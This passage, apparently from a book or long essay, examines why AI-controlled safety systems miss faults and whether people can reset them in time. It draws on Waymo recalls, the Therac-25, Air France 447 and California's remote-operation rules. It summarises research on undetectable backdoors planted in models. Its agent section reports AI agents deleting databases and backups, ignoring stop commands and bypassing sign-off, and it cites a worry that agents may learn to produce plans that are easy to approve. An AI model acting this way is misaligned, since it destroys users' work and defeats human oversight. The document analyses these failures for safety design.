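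Limits outside the AI remain useful, and the better vasopressor systems already cap both the dose and how fast it can change. Treatments that sustain life need a guaranteed minimum rate as well as a cap.

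## Faults that the system does not notice

Something has to trigger a lockout. A burner control shuts off the gas when its detector reports a lost flame, and the pacemakers entered Safety Mode because they had counted three resets. If no monitor reports a fault, the system keeps running, so having a safe stopped state doesn't help. Most fail-operational designs have the same weakness. For example, a backup steering computer needs a signal before it takes over.

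An *undetected fault* is one that is causing or could cause harm while no monitor in the system reports it. Engineers have a good method for estimating how often such faults disable conventional safety equipment, but it works badly for learned software.

### Counting hidden failures

An emergency valve, for example, should cut off fuel when the pressure gets too high. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the valve from closing when needed. The equipment runs automatic self-tests, and its *diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that these tests detect. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of 0.00001 an hour, or about one every 11 years, and the coverage is 90%, then undetected dangerous failures occur at a rate of 0.000001 an hour.

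These failures stay hidden until someone tests the valve fully, for example by making it close. A failure can occur at any point between two tests, so on average it has been there for half the interval by the time a test reveals it. That gives the standard approximation:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ undetected dangerous failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With a full test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or 0.0044. The valve would fail about once in every 230 times the plant needed it. Without self-tests, the result is 0.044, or once in 23. To reach 0.0044 by manual testing alone, someone would have to test the valve about every five weeks.

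The approximation assumes that failures are rare, that repairs are quick and that the full test finds everything. The last assumption is the least likely to hold. If the yearly test finds only 80% of the hidden failures and the valve stays in service for ten years, the other 20% build up over that time, and the average probability of failure rises from 0.0044 to about 0.012.

### Why learned software does not fit the formula

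The formula assumes that failures occur at random times. For example, a relay works on Monday and sticks on Tuesday, a test finds the fault, and a repair makes the relay as good as new.

Errors in learned software are *systematic*, meaning that they are present when the developer installs the model and appear whenever it receives a certain kind of input. The chance that a model misreads a junction doesn't grow with the time since its last test. If a yearly test always uses the same recorded scenes, the model gives the same answers every year, so repeating the test won't reveal errors on other scenes.

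A developer can still estimate a model's failure rate by running it on many cases. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.44%, the developer needs about 680 cases in a row without a failure. Those cases have to be a random sample of the ones the model will meet in use. Even then, if one trip in 10,000 meets a flooded road, there is a 93% chance that 680 trips include no flood, so a car that drove into every flood would probably pass. It would also meet the target, because its failure rate over all trips would be only 0.01%. But it would fail every time it met a flood, and so would every other car with the same software in the same storm.

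Standards bodies accept that learned software needs different treatment. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), an international technical report on functional safety and AI, divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can handle the first with existing safety standards. The second doesn't fully meet those standards, but extra methods can make up the difference. No known set of methods is enough for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that cannot affect one. One remedy it describes is a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits, similar to the run-time assurance described earlier. A follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, and *ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. None of these documents gives developers a figure for neural networks equivalent to the 90%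 in the valve example.

Whether a monitor can detect an error depends on where the error comes from. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, or the model may be wrong about an ordinary input. A sensor may be giving the model false readings. The equipment or the world may also have changed so slowly that no single moment looks abnormal.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A driving system may encounter something that was not in its training data, such as a lorry lying on its side. An *out-of-distribution detector* compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if it differs too much. The system can then slow down, stop or ask for help. Similar problems occur in hospitals when a model is used on a new group of patients or on scans taken in a different way.

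These detectors work reasonably well on standard tests, but they do much worse on inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) separates these "near" cases, such as an object that resembles one of the known classes, from "far" cases, such as photographs of textures shown to a model that classifies objects. A detector in a vehicle might well flag an overturned lorry but miss a flooded road, which can look a lot like a wet one.

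Some of this difficulty is mathematical. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learning method can be guaranteed to succeed. In their setup, the learner trains only on familiar examples and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. It succeeds if, given enough examples, it gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it. It must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a permitted family, without knowing which pair it faces.

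Proofs show that a learner generally has no guarantee of detecting unfamiliar inputs successfully when their distribution overlaps with that of familiar inputs, because the same input can then belong to either. Even without overlap, a learner that picks from a limited set of rules (technically, one of finite VC dimension) cannot succeed if it must handle every non-overlapping pair of distributions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that in a simplified case, with finitely many possible inputs and one familiar class, the learner succeeds if and only if it can choose from every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything.

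Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the requirements by allowing the learner to use any rule and letting the number of training examples vary from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. Detection was still impossible for the family of all non-overlapping pairs of distributions, because infinitely many such pairs are consistent with any finite set of examples.

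The positive results also assume that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance from familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. Nobody can say beforehand how many examples are enough unless the familiar inputs also occupy a region of limited size.

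These theorems rule out a detector that works without any assumption about the data, but none of them shows that a particular detector will fail on real roads. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data happen to have convenient properties, such as a gap. A manufacturer that relies on a detector should therefore be able to state its assumption. That assumption is hard to verify because it concerns the inputs that the training data lack.

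### Confident errors on ordinary inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags only unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor for errors on familiar ones might use the model's own confidence instead. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image classifiers of the time were typically overconfident, though a simple rescaling corrected much of the problem. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues later showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that calibration gets worse as inputs move away from the training data.

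Even perfect calibration doesn't identify individual errors. If a perfectly calibrated controller makes 10,000 decisions with 99% confidence, about 100 of them are wrong, and those have the same confidence score as the other 9,900. A second model can catch some of these errors, but models often make the same mistakes, as the comparison of 350 language models showed.

Some of Waymo's robotaxis made such errors in the autumn of 2025. They stopped correctly for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing for 3,067 cars, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. An August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. In some cases, the software then treated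 the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, so earlier tests of it would have been misleading. The fail-safe did not trip because the cars detected no fault. It is unclear from the filing whether the new prediction method was learned, although developers commonly use learned models for this task. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

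A simple rule outside the planning software might have prevented it. Once a car has stopped for a school bus, the rule would hold it there until the bus's signals turn off, overriding the planner if necessary. The cars had already recognized the buses, so the rule would not have needed any new perception.

The first violation that Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September, when one of its cars passed a stopped school bus. Waymo found the cause by analysing a rise in such events across its fleet, and the corrected software reached the last cars on 17 November. The violations continued after the update. Austin's school district had issued a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate because most of the incidents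 had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

### Floods and construction zones

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, the software could do this on any higher-speed road. Better sensors wouldn't have helped, because the software had already detected the water. Cruise's software, by contrast, had misjudged the impact.

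Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction was independent of the driving software but relied on timely warnings. On 20 May, a car got stuck in a sudden storm in Atlanta before the weather service had issued any alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect, as FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported.

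Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo that day. Her usual 20-minute trip took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck in water three times. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that the car entered one flooded road at normal speed, and that under a bridge it took the lane with deeper water while other cars got through on the left. If she is right about the speed, the car may not have detected the water. That would be a different error from the one in the recall, but it would have the same result.

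Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones involved two kinds of error. In April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognize signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the failures to not recognizing the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better cone detection would fix only the first problem. Waymo updated the software in June, but three of its cars later entered an active closure on US Route 101, and in November California barred the company from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), Waymo said the recent encounters on that road involved no injuries or collisions.

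These cases show that a mature system with a large fleet can repeat the same serious mistake without any monitor in the car stopping it. In Austin, much of the evidence came from the school district and cameras on its buses. The cases don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the company claims a fivefold reduction in injury-related crashes.

### Errors that someone planted

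Ordinary errors are accidental, so more testing tends to find more of them, but a hidden error that someone planted deliberately may be impossible to find with any test.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a customer who buys a model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier adds a *backdoor*, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature.

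This construction works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who are limited to trying inputs and seeing the answers. Someone who inspected the program might spot the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect the whole model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple kinds of network that rely on random features, and the proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. In both cases, "undetectable" means that no feasible amount of computing would find the backdoor.

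A hospital that buys an AI controller can't rule out a backdoor by acceptance testing, however many cases it runs. The results don't imply that existing driving systems or medical controllers contain backdoors, or that a given large network could hide one from inspection.

### False readings that look normal

An AI can also work as designed but receive wrong data. Two cases that involved no learned software show how this happens. A learned controller given the same data would do no better unless it had another source of information.

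The track circuits that protect a stopped train are a classic fail-safe design. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver, which reports the section as occupied when a train's wheels short-circuit that signal. A dead transmitter or a broken wire also cuts off the signal, so those failures stop trains.

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped one near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the moving train's operator, and ambulances took 52 to hospital, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to ISHN's *System safety glitches contributed to fatal DC Metrorail crash*, investigators found that a transmitter in the train detection system had generated a spurious signal that resembled a valid one and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The receiver therefore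 kept indicating that the track was empty while a train stood on it. The automatic train control should have slowed the second train to keep it clear of the first, as the NTSB explained, but it no longer detected the first train.

The designers had made sure that a missing signal would stop trains, but they had not allowed for a false signal. A different kind of monitor could have caught it by checking that a train reported in one section was still reported a moment later, either there or in the next section.

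The circuit's readings had fluctuated on and off since December 2007, according to Interference Technology. After two near-collisions at Rosslyn station in 2005, the transit authority had developed a better test for track circuits, but it never adopted the test across the system, so the test interval in the formula was effectively infinite. RT&S's *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA’s lack of safety culture* reports that investigators concluded the test would have identified the faulty circuit before the accident.

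In November 2025, the medical company Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read too low. About 3 million of the affected sensors had gone to the United States. NTD's *7 Deaths Potentially Linked to Faulty Glucose Sensors* reported that Abbott traced the problem to one production line. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026). Such reports don't prove that the sensors caused the harm. All seven deaths occurred outside the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*.

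The FDA was concerned that people might see a falsely low reading and eat sugar or skip insulin. An automated pump could also respond to such a reading by giving too little insulin. Suppose a sensor reads 4 mmol/L too low and the pump's target is 6. The pump will settle at a reading of 6 and a true level of 10, while its screen shows excellent control. If the true level is 7.5, the reading is 3.5 and the pump suspends insulin that the patient needs.

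The glucose reading of 6 is plausible, so it passes a range check. Only a measurement from another source, such as a finger-prick test, can expose the error. A second sensor from the same production line might not help, since both could read low.

### Gradual drift

Range checks and alarms for sudden jumps also miss slow changes. If a sensor drifts by 0.1 mmol/L a day, it will be wrong by 1.4 mmol/L after two weeks, yet no reading will differ noticeably from the one before. A slowly clouding camera lens is a similar case.

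A model can also become less accurate when its surroundings change, even if its own equipment stays the same. For example, a hospital might start admitting older patients, or a city might introduce a new type of tram. Each patient or tram may look normal enough to pass an out-of-distribution detector, while the model makes errors slightly more often.

A monitor for this kind of fault has to compare long periods. It can track the mix of inputs, which is fairly easy, or the error rate, which requires someone to establish the right answers. When errors are rare, a change in the error rate takes very long to detect. A hospital system that handles 50 cases a day and makes one serious error per 10,000 cases would make one about every 200 days. If the rate doubled, the hospital would see one about every 100 days, and it could take years to distinguish the increase from chance.

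A large fleet has an advantage here because it collects as much data in a day as one hospital does in years. Waymo found the cause of the school-bus errors this way, though the cause was a sudden change. But a fleet-wide comparison detects a problem only after many vehicles have made the mistake.

### People as detectors

The person using an AI may notice errors that software can't reliably detect. Researchers at Ohio State University tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, as described in the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The participants monitored patients remotely and rated their concern for each one from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

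Each participant worked through ten cases and always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases the AI also predicted, as a percentage, how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In others it highlighted relevant data, did both, or gave no help.

Participants performed between 50% and 60% better when the AI's prediction was accurate, but their performance fell by more than 100% when it was most wrong (the researchers' measure must be able to go below zero). The evidence against the prediction was on the same screen, and sometimes the data that the AI had highlighted contradicted it, but the highlighting made little difference. Mike Rayo, who directs the laboratory, said that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else.

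Most of the participants were students, and they rated their concern on a screen rather than treating patients at the bedside. An experienced nurse who can see and talk to the patient would probably catch more errors. The study also included bad predictions by design, so little can be inferred from it about how often an AI would mislead staff in practice. Still, it is fairly strong evidence against counting a person who sees the AI's answer first as an independent channel. Having the nurse enter a rating before seeing the AI's would preserve more of that independence.

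In Austin, a human check failed on a much simpler question. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo. The car stopped, waited and moved only after a person had cleared it to go, which is almost exactly how a lockout is supposed to work.

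### Protection that does not depend on noticing

A limit outside the AI, such as a dose cap, still works when the patient is unfamiliar or the model is confidently wrong, out of date or backdoored. It is weaker against false readings, because it may use them too. Washington's automatic train control was a limit meant to keep trains apart, and it failed because its only information about the track was wrong. A limit that depends on a measurement therefore needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type. With the glucose sensors that read low, the danger was too little insulin, so a cap on insulin would not have helped. The two-hour timer suggested earlier for insulin pumps would have helped somewhat, even if the sensor fault went undetected.

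Scheduled checks against an independent reference work well for false readings and drift. By the same reasoning as the valve formula, if a sensor fails at a random moment and the patient does a finger-prick test once a day, the fault lasts 12 hours on average before the test exposes it, and never more than 24, provided the patient compares the two numbers and acts on any mismatch. Such checks are much less useful for an error that appears only on rare inputs, because those inputs will almost always be absent when the check is done. People also have to carry out the checks, as the case of the unused track-circuit test shows.

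The third protection is to give the AI less authority, so that an undetected error does less damage before someone finds it. Suppose an agent may change an infusion rate by at most 10% an hour, and a nurse independently reviews the patient every two hours. The rate can then rise by no more than 21% between reviews. If the agent could change it by 50% an hour, it could more than double the rate in the same time.

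*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include technology companies, proposes monitoring software agents more closely the higher the stakes of their actions, the harder those actions are to reverse and the more freedom the agents' design gives them. By the same reasoning, a hospital that can't monitor an agent well can restrict it to actions that staff can easily undo.

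For vehicles, limiting authority mostly means driving in fewer places and conditions. When heavy rain flooded parts of the Bay Area in November 2026, Waymo suspended its service there, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The suspension protected cars that might have misjudged the water, and none of them had to detect it. The Atlanta storm shows how this can fail when the operator waits for a forecast before restricting service. A cautious operator would therefore set the threshold for suspending service well below the level at which roads flood, and accept more days without service.

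A timer can also trigger a lockout, so the lockout doesn't depend on detecting a fault. For example, an AI could have permission to adjust a patient's drug doses for four hours, after which the pump would hold a fixed rate until a clinician renewed the permission. The clinician would have to judge whether the AI had been doing well without an alarm to signal a problem, and probably while seeing a reassuring display from the AI itself.

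## Can people diagnose and reset in time?

A clinician who renews an AI's permission every four hours, or a householder who resets a burner, adds safety only if they actually decide whether the machine should run. If they approve it automatically, the lockout only delays the restart. To make that decision, they must be available before the stop itself does harm, understand the fault well enough to judge whether restarting is safe, and be free to refuse.

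### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking.

The cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Occasionally, a car requested confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant before crossing. The assistant advises the car but doesn't steer it. According to Axios, the advice is about the safest action, and the car typically then proceeds by itself.

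With so many traffic signals out at once, the requests spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo's cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to have the cars moved.

Waymo suspended the service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon. Tow truck operators said they had towed Waymos for hours, but the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, states that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. The two accounts may describe different cars.

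By Waymo's account, this could happen without any part of a car failing. The company had added the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom had already taken it.

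The change to the software matters most because it reduces the need for people, but it also removes a human check. The change is probably worthwhile at a dark junction, where the rule is simple and an assistant adds little by repeatedly confirming it. It would be less worthwhile where the software is often wrong.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty or the longest wait, so outsiders can't calculate how often the arrangement failed. Several experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Smith considered that and two other explanations. The cars might have rejected the assistants' recommendations, which raises the question of whether the person or the software makes the final decision. Or the company might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could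 handle. Waymo's description of a backlog fits a shortage of capacity, though it doesn't rule out lost connections in some places.

### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose a company with several thousand cars employs 50 remote assistants, each of whom can handle one request a minute. On an ordinary evening the cars send 20 requests a minute, so more than half the assistants are idle at any moment. A manager might reasonably think the team is too large.

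Then the lights go out, and the cars send 120 requests a minute. The assistants answer 50 of them, so the queue grows by 70 a minute. After ten minutes, 700 requests are waiting, and the last one will wait 700 ÷ 50 = 14 minutes. Even if demand then drops back to 20 a minute, the assistants need another 23 minutes to clear the backlog.

| Assistants | Requests a minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the last in line |
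|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | 700 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 120 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 60 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | None |

Halving the number of requests shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff, and a company can halve them with a software update instead of hiring 50 people. This makes Waymo's choice of remedy easy to understand.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. Suppose 12 of the 120 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an ambulance or standing in fast traffic. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, these cars also wait up to 14 minutes. If they answer urgent requests first, these cars hardly wait at all, and the longest wait for the others rises to about 18 minutes. That tradeoff is worthwhile, but the company's software has to recognize which requests are urgent.

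A real queue would probably be worse than this one. A waiting car can trap other cars, which then also ask for help, and the scene may have changed by the time an assistant looks at a request. Smith similarly warns that a poor system for managing requests could make delays keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

### What California requires of remote staff

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout "just a shot across the bow". In a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, he said regulators would be derelict if they didn't now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. Both thought operators should need further permits once their fleets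 passed a certain size.

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. It had been working on them since 2024, so they are only partly a response to the blackout. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which is part of these rules, distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car in real time, from a remote assistant, who only gives it information, advice or new goals.

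Remote assistants need a driving licence and training, and a company may give them only the types of request it has certified them to handle. They must be able to immobilize the car and to bring it to a controlled stop in its path. Remote drivers face stricter rules. Each needs a permit and a clean recent driving record, and the company has to describe how it will assess and reduce fatigue. The section on assistants has no fatigue requirement, although an assistant who answers a request every minute for hours could easily tire.

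From 1 July 2026, a company that applies for a driverless testing permit for lighter vehicles, or renews or modifies one, must also certify how it will respond in an emergency:

- It has a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, with enough staff to answer within 30 seconds.
- An official standing near a car can reach remote staff through the car's own voice link, also within 30 seconds.
- The staff who answer know the car's situation and can immobilize it, have it move as the official directs, or let the official move it.
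- Within two minutes of an official's message marking out an emergency area, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the 30-second and two-minute deadlines as duties of automated-vehicle companies in general.

The 30-second deadline for answering should let emergency crews reach someone quickly on a night like that of the blackout. But the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction. The testing rules don't set a deadline for the cars to leave, and a car in gridlock may be unable to.

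They also don't set a deadline for answering a car's own request for help, which was the weak point in the blackout. A company has to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available, but the California DMV text doesn't set a minimum number or specify a surge in requests that the team must be able to handle. In the invented queue, the company could describe its team of 50 accurately and still leave cars waiting 14 minutes.

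Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stopped at once. These reports should provide much better evidence than videos and news stories, which were the DMV's only sources on such stops until now, according to the California State Assembly paper. But the definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. A car that waits 14 minutes in a traffic lane, receives its answer and carries on doesn't seem to count. If the Assembly's account of the blackout is right, the reports would have left out many of the cars that stopped that night.

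### A restart that took one key

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that its maker, AECL, controlled largely with conventional software. The operator sat just outside the treatment room and so was available to respond, but patients still died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could shut down in two ways when it detected an error. After a *treatment suspend*, the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a *treatment pause*, which was for problems the designers thought less serious, the operator could press the P key ("proceed") once to resume treatment with the same settings. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, explains that the operator could do this up to five times before having to do a full reset. Even the pause was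 a lockout in the strict sense, because the beam stayed off until a person acted.

Many of the messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual didn't explain the numbers. Stops were also routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

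On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later said this meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, and she pressed P to proceed.

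The patient had in fact received an overdose. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to go for help when the second beam hit him. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

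Nobody could have intervened during that first second. The reset determined whether the beam fired again, but a careful operator who trusted the screen would probably have pressed the same key. A good reset decision depends on accurate readings, and these came from the system that had failed.

The hospital and the manufacturer then failed to find the fault despite having plenty of time and expertise, which is even less encouraging for lockouts. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital shut the machine down for testing the next day. Two AECL engineers spent a day on it without reproducing the error, and one of them reportedly said the machine couldn't overdose a patient. An independent firm ruled out an electrical fault that might have shocked the patient. The hospital's physicist found the calibration satisfactory, and the machine returned to service on 7 April. Four days later it displayed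 the same message and gave another patient a fatal overdose.

This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. He and the operator worked through what she had typed until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

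The older Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, and each time staff put it back into use without knowing what had caused the failure. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. The Therac-20 shows that staff can safely reset a machine without knowing why it failed if a limit outside the software still protects the patient.

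### When control comes back without warning

An operator who resets a stopped machine can take a moment to think, but one who takes over a running process from an automatic system has to diagnose the fault while controlling the process.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from normal law to alternate law, which has fewer protections.

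According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), from the French air accident investigators, the pilots' control inputs then destabilized the flight path, the crew didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they were late to recognize that the aircraft was leaving its path. It stalled and hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

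The aircraft was flyable when the pilots took over, and the disagreement between the airspeed readings was temporary. Holding the pitch and engine power roughly steady would probably have kept the aircraft safe until the readings agreed again. By most standards the pilots were well placed to take over, since they were trained and already in their seats, and they had several minutes. But the handover came at night with unreliable readings, and some of the computers' protections switched off just when the pilots needed them.

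The disconnection was a defensible response to bad data and involved no learned software. A design that held pitch and power steady for half a minute while telling the crew that the airspeed was unreliable might have given them time to find the right procedure. The transfer state in the York guidance on AI-controlled infusions serves the same purpose.

Drivers are much less prepared than pilots. In a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, the car drove under a lorry crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver had touched the wheel for 25 seconds in total, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system for months and posted videos praising it.

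### Stopping a software agent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, include that crash among 695 incidents from two public databases. They studied how interactions between people and AI agents break down, and whether the breakdowns change when the agent does more by itself. They counted an incident as high autonomy if the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or watched.

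Two researchers read the source reports and sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, which took more than 16 rounds of revision. Five of the types concern what a person could see, stop or undo:

| What the person lacked | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A view of what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| An easy way to pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 36 |
| Time to step in once the problem was visible | 60 | 54 |
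| A stop or handover that worked | 42 | 17 |
| A way to undo or repair the result | 42 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row. Nine in ten of the incidents that left no time to step in occurred at high autonomy, compared with about a third of the whole collection. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, because the databases contain only incidents that became public. Most of the incidents involved chatbots or office software, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that runs equipment would fail.

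One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent began mass-deleting a woman's email and kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she got to her computer and ended the process. At an Australian telecoms company, an agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

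Prohibitions that users typed in beforehand didn't hold reliably either, because the agent received them through the same channel as its other instructions and could weigh them against the rest. People who regained control usually did it from outside, for example by ending the process or unplugging the device. A pump or robot arm run by an agent therefore needs a stop that bypasses the agent. That stop may still come too late if the agent can destroy whatever staff would need for recovery, as the deleted backups show.

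Approval steps don't reliably solve the problem either. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the usual two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The same kind of failure could happen in a hospital if an agent worked under a nurse's login and the pump accepted the agent's confirmation as the nurse's.

### Whether supervision wears people out

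Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and because most are fine, people get used to approving them, which leads to "approval fatigue". People also lose the skills needed to spot a bad action because the agent now does the work. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

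Much of this extends an argument from 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The crew of Flight 447 and the Tesla driver fit that description fairly well. The loop through training is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Their position paper draws its recent evidence largely from coding, writing and users' own reports, not from people who supervise vehicles or drug pumps.

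They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person must keep track of. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. They accept that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

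Several of their remedies would suit a reset. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's, a practice the Ohio State study of nurses also supports. Managers could plant errors to check whether reviewers catch them, and rotate reviewers before they tire. Whoever approves a restart shouldn't benefit from it.

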